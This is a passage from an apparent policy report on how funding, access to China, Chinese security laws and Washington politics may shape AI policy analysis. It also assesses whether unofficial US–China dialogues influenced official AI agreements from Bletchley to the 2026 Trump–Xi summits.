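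Epoch AI's page is a good model for disclosure. It lists the donor, month and amount of every donation of $70,000 or more, and gives the purpose of some, such as $2.74 million from Coefficient Giving in March 2026 for a public tracker of data centers. If every bridging organization and critic did this, readers could see who had funded them when a report came out.

They would still need to know how much each organization depends on each donor. A $200,000 grant is 80% of a $250,000 budget but only 2% of a $10 million budget. It would also help to know whether a donor or client suggested the topic or commented on a draft. A conclusion that changed after a donor's comments would be documented influence. No such case appears in the grant records, but they are only a few lines long and probably wouldn't include one.

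Concordia could answer the most important question about its own work by publishing, with each update of the Risk Monitor, the share of its income that came from companies whose models it had ranked. It would not have to name them.

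## Access to China and self-censorship among Western analysts

Analysts who study Chinese AI policy through interviews need a visa, contacts who will talk and often a conference invitation. The Chinese government can refuse the visa and discourage the contacts. An analyst who knows this has a reason to avoid findings that might end the visits, even if no official makes a threat. Grant records don't reveal this dependence on access, because they only show who funds the analyst.

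The best-known description of this pressure is Perry Link's essay *The Anaconda in the Chandelier* (2002). Link, an American scholar of Chinese literature, compared Chinese censorship to a giant snake coiled in a chandelier, which hardly ever moves while the people below adjust their behavior on their own. He thought vague rules made this possible, because someone who doesn't know exactly why a colleague was arrested has to be careful about everything, not just the one thing that led to the arrest. After China arrested two sociologists, a US citizen and a legal US resident, as spies in 2001, a young professor canceled a research trip even though she studied the Tang dynasty, which ended in 907. In 1999, although nobody had threatened him, an American scholar turned down a television interview about Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China was suppressing, because he wanted to keep his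 access for fieldwork.

Perry Link relied on stories from acquaintances, most of them unnamed, and admitted that self-censorship is hard to measure because scholars may not notice it in themselves. China has barred him from the mainland since 1996, according to The Wire China's *Perry Link on Living with the Anaconda in the Chandelier* (2025). The ban may have given him a grievance, but it also meant he had less to lose by writing.

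Wanting to keep access to China can lead an analyst to drop a topic, soften the wording, withhold sources or leave the field. Dropped topics are the hardest to detect because there is no text to examine. A reader who knows Chinese can sometimes catch softened wording by checking the original document. Withholding a source's name is often right, but it makes claims harder to verify, as with the unnamed advisers in Carnegie's work. Departures change who writes later reports.

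### What surveys of China scholars found

In September 2018 a Washington Post editorial accused America's leading China experts of often staying silent about repression, partly for fear of losing visas. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2018) asked what evidence supported this and pointed to a new survey by two fellows from one of its programs.

For *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars*, Greitens and Truex (2019) emailed 1,967 people who study China but work outside the mainland, most of them in the United States, and received 562 complete replies (28.6%). For *Research Constraints and Scholarly Response*, Ito, Lim and colleagues (2026) put many of the same questions to 574 scholars in Japan in March 2025, and 362 replied (63.1%). Both surveys asked about the previous ten years.

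| Experience | Greitens and Truex, 2018 | Ito and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Denied access to an archive or its materials | 21% (26% of those who use archives) | 7.5% |
| Interviewee withdrew | 17% of those who do interviews or observation | 6.6% |
| Authorities contacted a Chinese colleague or friend | 12% | 7.7% |
| Questioned by the authorities | 9% | Not given |
| Difficulty getting a visa | 5% | Not given |
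| Briefly detained or physically threatened | 2.5% | 3% |
| Notes or devices confiscated | About 2% | 2.8% |
| Believed they were banned from China | 2.1% | Not given |

People who have had trouble in China may be more likely to answer a survey about it. If the authorities had questioned none of the 1,405 people who did not answer Greitens and Truex's survey, the true rate would be 2.6%, not 9%. Others may have been too frightened to answer, which would push the true rate up. The Japanese survey had a much higher response rate and mostly lower figures, which fits the first kind of bias. But its figures may also be lower because nearly half its respondents worked in history, literature or philosophy, some of them on ancient China.

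In the 2018 survey, 67% of scholars thought their research was sensitive, although 57% reported no repressive experience. About 70% agreed that self-censorship was a problem in the field (the paper's summary gives 68%), and only 7% disagreed. This is an opinion about the whole field, and a significant number of respondents said that they did not censor themselves. Only 20% called political pressure from China a very important influence on their research and publications, compared with 35% for funding and 41% for tenure and promotion.

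Both surveys also asked what scholars had done to manage the risk.

| Response | Greitens and Truex, 2018 | Ito and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Used different wording | 48.9% | 16.6% |
| Changed the project to make it less sensitive | 23.7% | 13.8% |
| Abandoned a project | 15.5% | 10.5% |
| Left Chinese sources or collaborators unnamed | Not given | 24.9% |

Greitens and Truex's figure of 48.9% is easy to misuse because it covers only how scholars described their projects in China. A scholar who tells a county official that she studies "public administration" may still write about censorship in English. The respondents all objected to altering research findings, but they disagreed about whether it is wrong for a scholar to avoid criticizing China in newspapers or on social media. That disagreement matters more for policy analysts than for professors, because most of an analyst's job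 is writing for the public and for officials.

Both surveys questioned only people still in the field, so neither could count those who had left. Ito and colleagues found that 43.2% of the scholars who supervise graduate students had encouraged them to consider political sensitivity or rethink a topic. Among political scientists and lawyers, the figure was 55.6%. Students who take that advice are not counted in surveys as having given up a subject.

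The 2018 figures may be out of date. In December of that year China detained Michael Kovrig, a Canadian who worked for a conflict research organization, and the pandemic later closed the border. In *Researching China in Hard Times* (January 2024), Truex doubted that his results still held. He described reports that Chinese interviewees were turning down researchers with Western affiliations or saying less than before, and warned that new security rules could bring heavy penalties just for collecting data. But USCET's *Resource Hub for U.S. Academic Travel to China* (2026), a guide for travelers, still relies on the 2018 figures.

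Surveys in Europe have found similar worries but are weaker evidence about research. In a British survey, 40% of China specialists said they censored themselves when teaching Chinese students, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scholars 'more likely to self-censor' when teaching Chinese students* (2022). Only 1,500 of the 25,000 academics invited replied. A 2025 report on Chinese interference at British universities was based on an anonymous survey of 50 academics, according to JURIST's *Report reveals Chinese influence on UK schools and students* (2025).

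### How far the findings apply to AI analysts

None of these surveys reports separate results for people who study AI policy, and only 37 of Greitens and Truex's 562 respondents worked at think tanks or nonprofits. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about Carnegie and the Oxford groups.

AI analysts seldom need archives, so the most common problem in the 2018 survey hardly concerns them. Japan's specialists in economics, business and public policy may be a closer match. Chinese authorities had told only 8.3% of them that their research was sensitive, yet 13.9% reported serious pressure such as interrogation or detention, one of the highest rates of any field. Ito and colleagues suggest that this is because these specialists do so many local interviews. Analysts who interview staff at Chinese AI companies are in much the same position, because their subject sounds harmless but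 they have a lot of contact with people the state watches.

The risk also depends on the topic. Scholars with visa trouble in the 2018 survey disproportionately studied ethnicity, religion and human rights. By analogy, a report on face recognition in Xinjiang would endanger a visa far more than one on loss of control over AI, which Xi has said the world should prevent. Fear of losing access would therefore push researchers away from studying surveillance, and the interests of AI safety donors may do the same. Ollier-Malaterre, Szwajnoch, Trauth-Goik and colleagues, who study digital surveillance, censorship and other sensitive topics, report in *Navigating Through the Fog* (2026) that they struggle to get good information and to keep the people they talk to safe.

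*American International Relations and Security Programs Focused on China* (Berris, Costigan and colleagues, 2021) surveyed institutions, so it bears more directly on the bridging organizations. Of the 125 American organizations contacted, 82 replied, 27 of them think tanks. Track 1.5 or Track II talks were a high priority for 28 of the 82. Berris and colleagues concluded that tighter controls in China influenced which topics the organizations could usefully address, and some respondents feared for their own safety there. The report doesn't include a count of dropped topics. It came from the National Committee, which arranges such talks itself and so has its own interest in access.

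Public statements by AI analysts about refused visas or abandoned topics are hard to find, which could mean that such things are rare or that people keep quiet about them. Anonymous publication is one small clue. The *China x AI Reference list* includes an anonymous 2023 essay on how strict AI rules hurt Chinese companies, and ChinaTalk's article on the Politburo's AI study session was also anonymous. Only 1.6% of Greitens and Truex's respondents had ever published a project anonymously. The two writers may have wanted to protect a visa, but they may equally have had relatives in China or an employer with strict rules.

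There is better evidence that access does not stop analysts from publishing unwelcome findings. Sheehan's criticism of Chinese information control is one example. After visiting WAIC in 2026, Alvin Graylin made two points, in a publication with colleagues, that are unflattering to a government that wants technological independence. He wrote that Chinese companies still train their best models largely on advanced foreign chips, which they use through partners abroad, and he quoted an unnamed practitioner who rated Huawei's chips below Nvidia's H100, released in 2022.

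Graylin also passed on a ranked list of what his contacts wanted from Washington, starting with the removal of Chinese companies from sanctions and export control lists. He clearly labeled these as requests and set out the case against granting them. But even without self-censorship, an analyst who spends a week among people with the same complaint is likely to give it more space than one who stayed at home.

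### Analysts without access, and pressure in Washington

An analyst who never goes to China has no access to lose, but depends almost entirely on published texts. Such an analyst would have missed what Sheehan's contacts told him about the origin of the delivery workers' clause. The reading list advises people without Chinese language skills or experience of living in China to be cautious about forming strong views, and adds that the subject is very hard even for those who have both.

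Truex complains that many of the new "China experts" in the United States have never been to China and speak no Mandarin, and that policy circles treat this ignorance as a sign of moral purity. He is defending his own profession, and he also rejects as false the charge that the whole field censors itself to keep its visas. In his survey, 70% of scholars saw self-censorship as a problem. That is a large share, but it is consistent with his position, because a problem can be common without affecting everyone.

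American analysts also face pressure at home over what they say about China. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) surveyed staff and affiliates of 102 American think tanks and other organizations in 2023, and interviewed 55 foreign policy professionals. About 22% of the 495 survey respondents said that they or their colleagues had felt social pressure to express certain views on China policy. Of 75 people who described an example, 60 had felt pushed to be more hawkish. Respondents with the least confrontational views reported pressure about twice as often as those with the most confrontational views (34% versus 16%).

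Interviewees seldom described outright censorship. More often, they began by stressing the threat from China so that officials would listen to a moderate proposal, which Cerny and Truex call "discourse mirroring". One interviewee called "engagement" a "dirty word", and others considered leaving the profession. Mirroring could easily mislead readers of AI policy reports, because an analyst who favors talks with Beijing may present them as a way to win the competition.

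Cerny and Truex also ran an experiment in which they told half the respondents that their answers were anonymous and asked the other half to type in their names. This made little difference in the full sample. Among people who reported social pressure, those who had given their names gave more hawkish answers to several questions, typically by a quarter to half a point on a five-point scale.

The result for that group is tentative. Cerny and Truex asked about pressure only at the end of the survey, so giving a name may have affected who admitted feeling it. Some people also quit when asked for their names, and only 6.3% of those invited completed the survey. Both researchers disclose that they are Democrats associated with less confrontational views on China. The pressure isn't always to be hawkish, since one respondent working in global development felt an unwritten pressure to support cooperation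 with China.

American rules also make access harder. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Clouded Vision*, some universities have banned faculty from accepting Chinese money for flights, hotels and speaking fees. The US–China science agreement, renewed in December 2024, no longer covers the social sciences, so scholars in those fields can't count on either government to help them get into China.

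Pressure from Beijing and pressure from Washington can distort the same report in different ways, so they do not necessarily cancel out. An analyst could leave out surveillance to keep a visa and exaggerate the Chinese threat to keep an audience in Congress.

### A test of whether access changes conclusions

A researcher could test this with a single Chinese document that many analysts have written about, such as version 3.0 of TC260's framework. The researcher would first sort the analysts by how often they had visited China in the past two years, whether they interviewed people there and whether they helped to run dialogues. Readers who didn't know who wrote each analysis would then score it on whether it mentioned censorship and surveillance, how it translated *anquan*, and whether it made clear that the framework is not binding.

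If analysts with access to China failed to mention censorship more often than others, that would support the suspicion of self-censorship but not prove it, because Chinese hosts may simply invite people who already write that way. Following the same analysts over time would be a better test. From 2020 through 2022, hardly any foreign researchers could enter China, but most presumably hoped to return. They lost the information that visits provide but still had a reason to be careful. An analyst whom China bans permanently loses both. If banned analysts became blunter and those shut out by the pandemic did not, the change would more likely come from having less reason for caution than from having less information, though anger at the ban could also explain it.

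None of the surveys above makes this comparison. Cerny and Truex's experiment is similar, but it varied anonymity instead of access. Singer and Colville's competing interpretations of the companies' safety pledge can't replace the comparison either, because the two were asking different questions. Analysts with access are few, and they also disagree with each other, as Graylin and Paul Triolo did after WAIC 2026. The comparison would therefore probably detect only a large effect.

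## Legal and political limits on organizations based in China

A foreign analyst who annoys Chinese officials may lose a visa, but an analyst who lives in Beijing faces greater risks, because the authorities there can search an office, detain staff or stop someone from leaving the country. The laws that allow this don't forbid Chinese organizations to explain public documents to foreigners, but they are worded so broadly that an author often can't tell in advance whether an interview, an internal memo or a foreign grant will cause trouble.

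### Foreign money and foreign partners

China's law on overseas non-governmental organizations (NGOs), in force since January 2017, covers non-profits from outside the mainland, including foundations and think tanks. An organization registered in Beijing isn't one of these, but many of its possible donors and partners are. According to an English text published by the Beijing police, such a non-profit must either register an office, with the approval of a Chinese sponsor and the police, or work with a Chinese partner that files papers for a temporary activity. Otherwise it may not pay anyone in the mainland to carry out activities for it. Anyone who knowingly takes the money is liable too, and the police can confiscate it and, in serious cases, detain those responsible for up to ten days.

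The law also bars foreign non-profits from "political activities" but does not define the term. A grant to test models for biological risks looks like science, one of the fields the law allows, but a grant to advise ministries on an AI law might count as political. A foreign organization that spreads "harmful information" can end up on a list that bars it from working in China again. Donors who want to keep working there therefore have one more reason to fund projects on loss of control rather than surveillance.

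### Data, documents and interviews

The National People's Congress's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise. Its strictest rules apply to "core data", such as data on national security, and to "important data", which ministries and local governments are supposed to list in catalogs. An organization that unlawfully sends important data abroad can be fined up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). The law also forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement without approval. This rule would apply to a request from an American export-control investigator, but not to an English newsletter. An office in Singapore offers only limited protection, because the law also claims authority over data handling abroad that harms China's national security or public interests.

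The espionage law is more worrying for researchers. Under the National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), espionage includes stealing or illegally providing documents or data "related to national security or interests", even if no foreign spy agency is involved. The law firm Pillsbury says the 2023 revision gave such material the same protection as state secrets. The law also covers "other espionage activities". If a case may involve a crime, secrecy officials can decide during the investigation whether a document was a state secret, so an author can't always know beforehand.

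Chinese investigators may inspect phones and computers, and anyone they question about espionage must answer truthfully, so an author in Beijing can't reliably promise to protect a source. The National People's Congress allows up to 15 days' detention, fines and the loss of an organization's license or registration for espionage too minor to count as a crime.

An older set of rules, the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Measures for the Administration of Foreign-related Investigation* (2004), covers "social investigations", which means collecting social information by questionnaire, interview, observation or other means. If the results will go to a foreign organization, the researchers need a license and approval for the project, and must submit their interview outline. When the rules came out, officials said they were meant to protect state secrets and social stability, according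 to CECC's *Statistics Bureau Explains Regulation of Surveys Involving Foreigners* (2004), a note from a US congressional commission. Read literally, the rules could apply to someone who asks 20 Chinese engineers about safety testing for an English report, though officials might not enforce them against such a small project.

In April 2026 the State Council added a regulation on supply chains. Article 13, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Moves to Shield Supply Chains and Formalize Retaliation Powers* (2026), directs authorities to act against anyone who collects supply-chain information in China in violation of existing rules. Law firms interpret the article differently. CMS's *China Releases Key Regulations to Safeguard Industrial and Supply Chain Security* says that it creates no new prohibition, though its scope is undefined. Morgan Lewis' *China Enacts First Comprehensive Regulations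 on Industrial and Supply Chain Security* (2026) advises companies to assume that any structured collection of data about a Chinese firm's supply chain could attract scrutiny. Law firms sell advice on such risks and have some reason to be cautious. Still, a Beijing-based author would need to be careful when writing, as Alvin Graylin does, about the foreign chips on which Chinese companies train their models.

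### Why vague rules deter so much

Suppose a group in Beijing has ten critical findings, and a precise law forbids it to publish one of them. The group drops that one and publishes nine. Now suppose the law is vague, and the group thinks that publishing each finding carries an independent 2% chance of a raid that would shut the group down. Publishing all ten would carry a risk of about 18% (1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>). A cautious director might drop most of them, even if a court would have found nine lawful. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate Perry Link's image of the anaconda, in which a vague threat can lead people to censor themselves even when no one carries it out.

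Enforcement has done little to make the rules clearer. In March 2023 the authorities closed the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five local employees, CNN (2023) reported. The city's statistics bureau then confiscated 5.34 million yuan from Mintz and fined it the same amount for 37 unapproved "foreign-related statistical investigations", according to Insurance Journal (2023). The fine was more than 170 times the 30,000-yuan maximum in the original 2004 rules, so the bureau must have relied on something else as well.

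Mintz was raided a month before the legislature revised the espionage law, and it was fined for unapproved surveys, though AP's *China fines US research firm $1.5 million in crackdown on information-gathering* (2023) links the raids on consultancies to the expanded anti-spying rules. *China’s penalties on Mintz Group in accordance with laws, regulations*, in the state newspaper Global Times, argued that Mintz had broken the law by working without approval. That may be true, but the bureau's notice gave no details of the violation, so other researchers can't learn much from the case. Michigan Public (2025) reported that it was still unclear what statistics were involved. By then Mintz's employees had been released and the firm had closed its operations in Beijing and Hong Kong.

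In May 2023 state television showed a raid on Capvision, a consultancy that arranged paid conversations between clients and industry experts, and accused it of helping foreigners get sensitive information. Capvision is a closer parallel for AI researchers because its main business was interviews with experts. However, both firms sold private research to clients, so neither case shows that the authorities would treat a published report on AI safety the same way.

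### Limits on travel

Reported travel limits on Chinese AI experts have tightened since early 2025. GZERO Media (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials were warning leading researchers and executives to avoid the United States but had not formally banned travel there. By May 2026, top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to go abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). In September, Bloomberg reported that the requirement now covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to a summary by InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site. Both Bloomberg reports rely on unnamed sources.

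On September 15, 2026, China also introduced public rules imposing exit bans on citizens it considers a danger to industrial or technological security, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). The Thai news agency InfoQuest, citing Japan's Kyodo, adds that the rules target technology executives and engineers, including Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies, but that nobody knows how officials will apply them. The espionage law already let the state stop citizens from leaving if they might harm national security once abroad.

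Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* notes that China was already limiting travel by senior researchers at public educational institutions. Foreign participants in a dialogue in Munich may therefore meet only the Chinese experts whom officials allowed to come. These limits make organizations in Beijing more useful to foreign readers, because their staff can talk to engineers who can't travel. Such organizations have still sent people abroad. Concordia's delegation visited OpenAI in October 2026, a few weeks after the new rules took effect.

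### Company, non-profit or university center

In a 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Brian Tse called Concordia an "independent social enterprise", a term that describes its purpose more than its legal status. AppInChina (2008), a translation of one region's licensing instructions for foreign-related surveys, lists enterprises, public institutions, social organizations and private non-enterprise entities, but no "social enterprise". A group that uses the label must register as something else, often a company.

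| | Company | Registered non-profit | University center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner for a foreign non-profit's temporary project | Not on the legal list | Yes | Yes, through the university |
| Usual income | Fees | Grants and donations | Public money and commissioned research |
| Who can most easily object to a report | Clients and regulators | Its supervising authority | University leaders |

The first row matters most for independence. The NGO law's list of Chinese partners includes state bodies, public institutions and social organizations, but not companies. A foreign foundation therefore has no obvious way to fund a short project at a Beijing company, and it isn't clear whether buying a report from the company would count as paying for an "activity". A company can avoid the question by relying on fees from Chinese clients, but some of those clients may be the AI developers it writes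 about.

A registered non-profit can work with foreign foundations more easily, but it usually has to satisfy both a supervising authority and the office that registers it. The State Council revised the registration rules in March 2026. LexisNexis China's *State Council to Revise Administrative Regulations on the Registration of Social Organizations* (2026) describes changes that mainly concern mergers and closures.

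University centers have the easiest access to foreign scholars because the NGO law leaves academic exchanges to separate regulations. The centers must still respect the law's ban on harming national security or interests. A center like Tsinghua's CISS also belongs to a large public university, whose leaders would have to answer for a report that angered the government. A company's director is responsible for a smaller institution but also has less protection.

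### A state laboratory ignores a test result

In a hypothetical case, a leading state laboratory finds in an internal test that its new model can help amateurs make a dangerous virus. The managers release the model for anyone to download. An engineer tells an analyst in Beijing about the test and offers her a copy of the results.

| Evidence | Could she publish it in English? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
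| The lab's public report mentions no biological tests | Yes | Little |
| Her own tests of the model produce dangerous answers | Probably | The lab may stop working with her |
| The engineer says that managers knew | Only in vague terms | Investigators could identify the engineer |
| The internal test results | Not without serious legal risk | They may be "related to national security or interests" |

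Translating the public report would be the safest part, since anyone in China can already read the original, but translating the internal results for foreigners could count as illegally providing them. She could quote the lab's public claim of thorough testing and put her own scores next to it, but she couldn't safely explain why she doubted the claim.

Her article would probably say that the model had failed an outside test and that the lab had reported no biological testing. A Western government could use that to warn people about the model, but it would not learn that the managers had known about the danger, which is the most important fact for judging whether to trust the lab's future promises.

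She might also report the problem privately to the lab or a regulator. That could get it fixed sooner than an article would, and researchers who find software security flaws often do the same before they publish. But if she never published, foreign readers couldn't tell whether her silence came from discretion, fear or loyalty to a partner.

An analyst in London could publish the internal results with much less personal risk, but could not protect the engineer from the Chinese police. The analyst would also be less likely to have met the engineer. Some of these obstacles exist outside China too, since an employee who leaked test results from an American lab would probably break a confidentiality agreement.

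### What authors gain by being in Beijing

Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that Concordia takes part in national standards committees and advises government bodies. He also thought that technology and policy circles were much more closely connected in Chinese cities than Silicon Valley and Washington are. People in those circles can hear why a clause was removed from a draft standard, which readers abroad cannot learn from the text alone. Native readers also notice when an official text departs from a stock phrase, as Concordia's native readers did with the Party's English wording for AI *anquan* in 2024.

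Being trusted can help an organization produce evidence as well as get invitations. Concordia's staff contributed to a technical report that evaluated more than 20 models in seven areas of risk. The report is linked to the framework they wrote with Shanghai AI Lab. Concordia could have tested open models without a partner, but the partnership gives it a chance to influence what a state-backed lab tests next.

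Authors in China do publish criticism, such as Concordia's Risk Monitor and CAICT's tests of coding models. Journalists have gone further in covering self-driving cars. In late 2025 a test vehicle from Hello, a bike-sharing company that had expanded into self-driving cars, ran over two pedestrians in Hunan province. As Alex Colville recounts for the China Media Project, industry insiders told Caixin that it was China's first serious self-driving accident. The news outlet Jiemian reported an earlier collision and quoted an insider who said the company could not have gathered enough road data in the six months since it was founded.

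All these examples concern companies or products. Colville, who works outside the mainland's legal system, used the accident to argue that enterprises and provincial governments often put economic goals ahead of safety. An author in Beijing would find that argument harder to publish. Criticism of the state can also appear and then vanish, as Lao Dongyan's posts on surveillance did.

When a report from a Beijing-based organization leaves out an unflattering fact, a reader can check whether Chinese media had already covered it. If Caixin had run the story, fear of the law is a weak explanation for the omission, and lack of space or a client's interests may explain it better. If nobody in China had published it, pressure is more plausible, but the author may not have known about it.

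## Whether these reports led Western governments to include Beijing

Western governments have brought China into talks on AI several times since 2023. Britain invited it to a summit at Bletchley Park. President Biden opened official talks and later agreed with Xi on human control of nuclear weapons, and in 2026 President Trump agreed to a new dialogue. Bridging organizations had published reports or held private talks before most of these decisions, and some of the people involved believe this work helped.

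### What would count as influence

A report or dialogue influenced a decision if the government would otherwise have decided differently, acted later or used different words. Timing is weak evidence of influence. The 14 Brookings–Tsinghua rounds were about six months apart, so a summit on a random date would have followed one by about three months on average. A round held shortly before a summit is therefore almost no evidence that it influenced the summit. Timing is more useful for ruling out influence when a report appeared after the decision.

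Matching language is better evidence of influence when the words are unusual and have one known source. The 2026 summits provide an example unrelated to AI. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* notes that in May the White House adopted Xi's new phrase for the relationship, "constructive strategic stability". The American text based it on "fairness and reciprocity". By September both governments were writing "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and the added word probably came from Beijing, which often asks for respect. No line about AI in the official texts can be traced as clearly to a think tank.

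The best evidence would be testimony from the people who made the decision, or internal records showing what they had read. Participants in unofficial talks can also testify, but they have a stake in the answer and rarely see the decision being made. Most of these records are still closed. British government files usually open after 20 years, and the public can't request Biden's White House papers until 2030.

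### Britain's invitation to Bletchley

Britain announced its AI Safety Summit in June 2023 and confirmed in September that it had invited China. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, argued that Britain could not protect its public from AI's risks if it excluded one of the leading AI nations. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said in a speech six days before the summit that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

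Both reasons concern China's power in AI and apply whether or not Chinese officials worry about safety, so a minister who thought China was reckless could also have used them.

Concordia's first report on AI safety in China and the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, held in Oxfordshire, both came in October, after the invitation, so neither can have caused it. Sheehan's first paper on Chinese AI rules came out in July, early enough for a British official to have used it, but the ministers' explanations show no sign of it. Someone may also have briefed the government privately.

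Ordinary diplomacy is enough to explain the invitation. Cleverly wanted to reopen contacts with Beijing. He had visited at the end of August, the first British foreign secretary to do so in five years. A summit that claimed to be global would also have looked odd without China, one of the two largest AI powers.

The report could have mattered more in October, when the invitation was under attack. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, publicly urged him to withdraw it. The 160-page survey of Chinese safety work would have helped anyone defending the invitation, but Sunak defended it on other grounds.

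China's invitation was also limited. A Chinese vice minister of science and technology spoke on the first day, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration. On the second day, Sunak met a smaller group of governments and companies to agree on testing new models before release, and China was not among the governments that backed the plan. Concordia's report cannot be credited with the invitation, and any influence from earlier work is a guess.

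### The Geneva talks of May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI when they met near San Francisco on November 15, 2023. The American government said the talks were meant to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety.

In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, a former official who took part in unofficial talks said that without those talks AI "probably wouldn't have been" among the summit's seven agreed outcomes. This person argued that because the subject was so complicated, officials on both sides first had to become comfortable recommending it to their leaders. Former officials helped by telling their old colleagues about the talks "over a beer".

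The group also had more formal contacts, meeting Pentagon staff before a May 2024 round in Thailand, held around the time of the Geneva talks, and planning to report back afterward. Those meetings show that American officials were willing to listen in 2024, but the meetings happened too late to explain what the presidents agreed in 2023.

This is the most direct evidence that unofficial talks influenced any of the four decisions, but it is fairly weak. The witness was anonymous, had left government and was defending a project that takes up a lot of participants' time. The claim is about what would have happened otherwise, and the witness did not describe seeing anyone make the decision.

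Brookings cannot simply take the credit either. DefenseScoop does not name the organizer, but it reports that this series took up AI in about 2018, at least several months before the first Brookings–Tsinghua round, so the series was probably a different dialogue. Brookings made a more modest claim in April 2024, writing that one aim of its teams' discreet work was to "help lay a path" for official talks.

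There are several rival explanations. Both governments wanted to repair relations after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, and they needed agreements that required little of either side. The same summit restored contacts between the two militaries and produced a working group on drugs. ChatGPT had also made AI hard for leaders to ignore. Two weeks before the summit, Biden had signed a broad executive order on AI, and officials from both countries had attended Bletchley.

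The delegations met on May 14, 2024. Staff from the White House and the State Department led the American side, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese side. Afterward the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese said they had objected to American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement.

Ryan Hass later called the session "shambolic" on the Brookings podcast. He blamed poor diplomatic preparation, which left the two sides with different expectations about the agenda and the results. If years of unofficial talks were supposed to help the governments understand each other, his criticism suggests they had not helped enough. Weeks before Geneva, Brookings had published a list of possible subjects, including military AI, attacks on infrastructure, dangerous pathogens and deepfakes.

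Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the Brookings dialogue, gives a much more favorable account in the essays published by Tsinghua CISS. He writes that the Geneva meeting made AI a "standing item" in official talks. That is hard to reconcile with the two years the governments then went without a second session.

Unofficial talks may well have helped put AI on the presidents' agenda in 2023, but there is no good evidence that the Brookings dialogue in particular was decisive, or that unofficial talks improved the official talks that followed.

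### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on November 16, 2024. Both governments wrote afterward that the two leaders had affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Seven months earlier, the experts' points of agreement published by Brookings had included the principle that humans must "maintain control over and be responsible for the final decision to use nuclear weapons". No other unofficial text comes as close to the wording of an official agreement on AI.

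But the two texts may match because both draw on an earlier source. The Pentagon had promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keep a human "in the loop" for such decisions, and Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. The White House could therefore have taken the idea and the wording from these statements rather than from Brookings.

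Beijing was the side that changed its position in November 2024, so if the dialogue influenced either side, it was more likely Beijing. Chinese experts who had already accepted the principle could have told their government that it was safe to agree. Tsinghua CISS does research for the foreign ministry, so it had a way to pass on that advice. No Chinese official has publicly said that this happened, and Sun does not credit the dialogue when he describes the agreement.

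The statement also required no inspections and no change to either country's weapons, and it gave Biden an achievement two months before he left office. It did not soften American technology policy. Just over two weeks later, the United States again tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China.

Of the four decisions, this is the one the Brookings dialogue is most likely to have influenced. The evidence is similar wording and a plausible route through Beijing. Any such influence would explain more about how China came to accept an American position than about how Washington came to include China.

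### What the governments agreed in 2026

Trump's first meeting with Xi in his second term, in South Korea in October 2025, produced little on AI. According to Concordia AI, Xi said the two countries had good prospects for cooperation on AI, but the American side did not acknowledge discussing it. Sun later wrote that both sides had said they would continue to cooperate. Concordia's account, written soon after the meeting, is more useful because it separates what each government said.

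The same care is necessary for the three meetings of 2026.

| Meeting | American written account | Published Chinese account | From spoken remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Nothing on AI | The leaders agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI | A "protocol" to keep AI models from nonstate actors |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue"; next exchange by November; a channel for incidents | An "AI Dialogue"; next exchange in November; a channel for incidents | Trump's reluctance to add new guardrails |
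| Shenzhen, November | No text cited in news reports of the military agreement | Xi called for preventing AI risks and keeping AI under human control | An agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions |

In May the written record of the AI dialogue was almost entirely Chinese. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and new access for American beef, but does not mention AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced the dialogue on May 19, in answer to a question. The "protocol" comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Wraps China Visit*. More broadly, each government cited agreements that the other did not immediately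 confirm, as Mulrenan (2026) noted in *Xi-Trump summit suggests parity between the ‘great powers’*.

The September texts match much more closely. The American version, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese one, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), both describe a dialogue on "risks and benefits". However, the White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

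Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. The missing definition matters because even the experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue define loss of control differently.

The November agreement on military AI is the least certain of all. In a television interview the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A drone that chose its own target in a small raid would break the first rule but not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans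 in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

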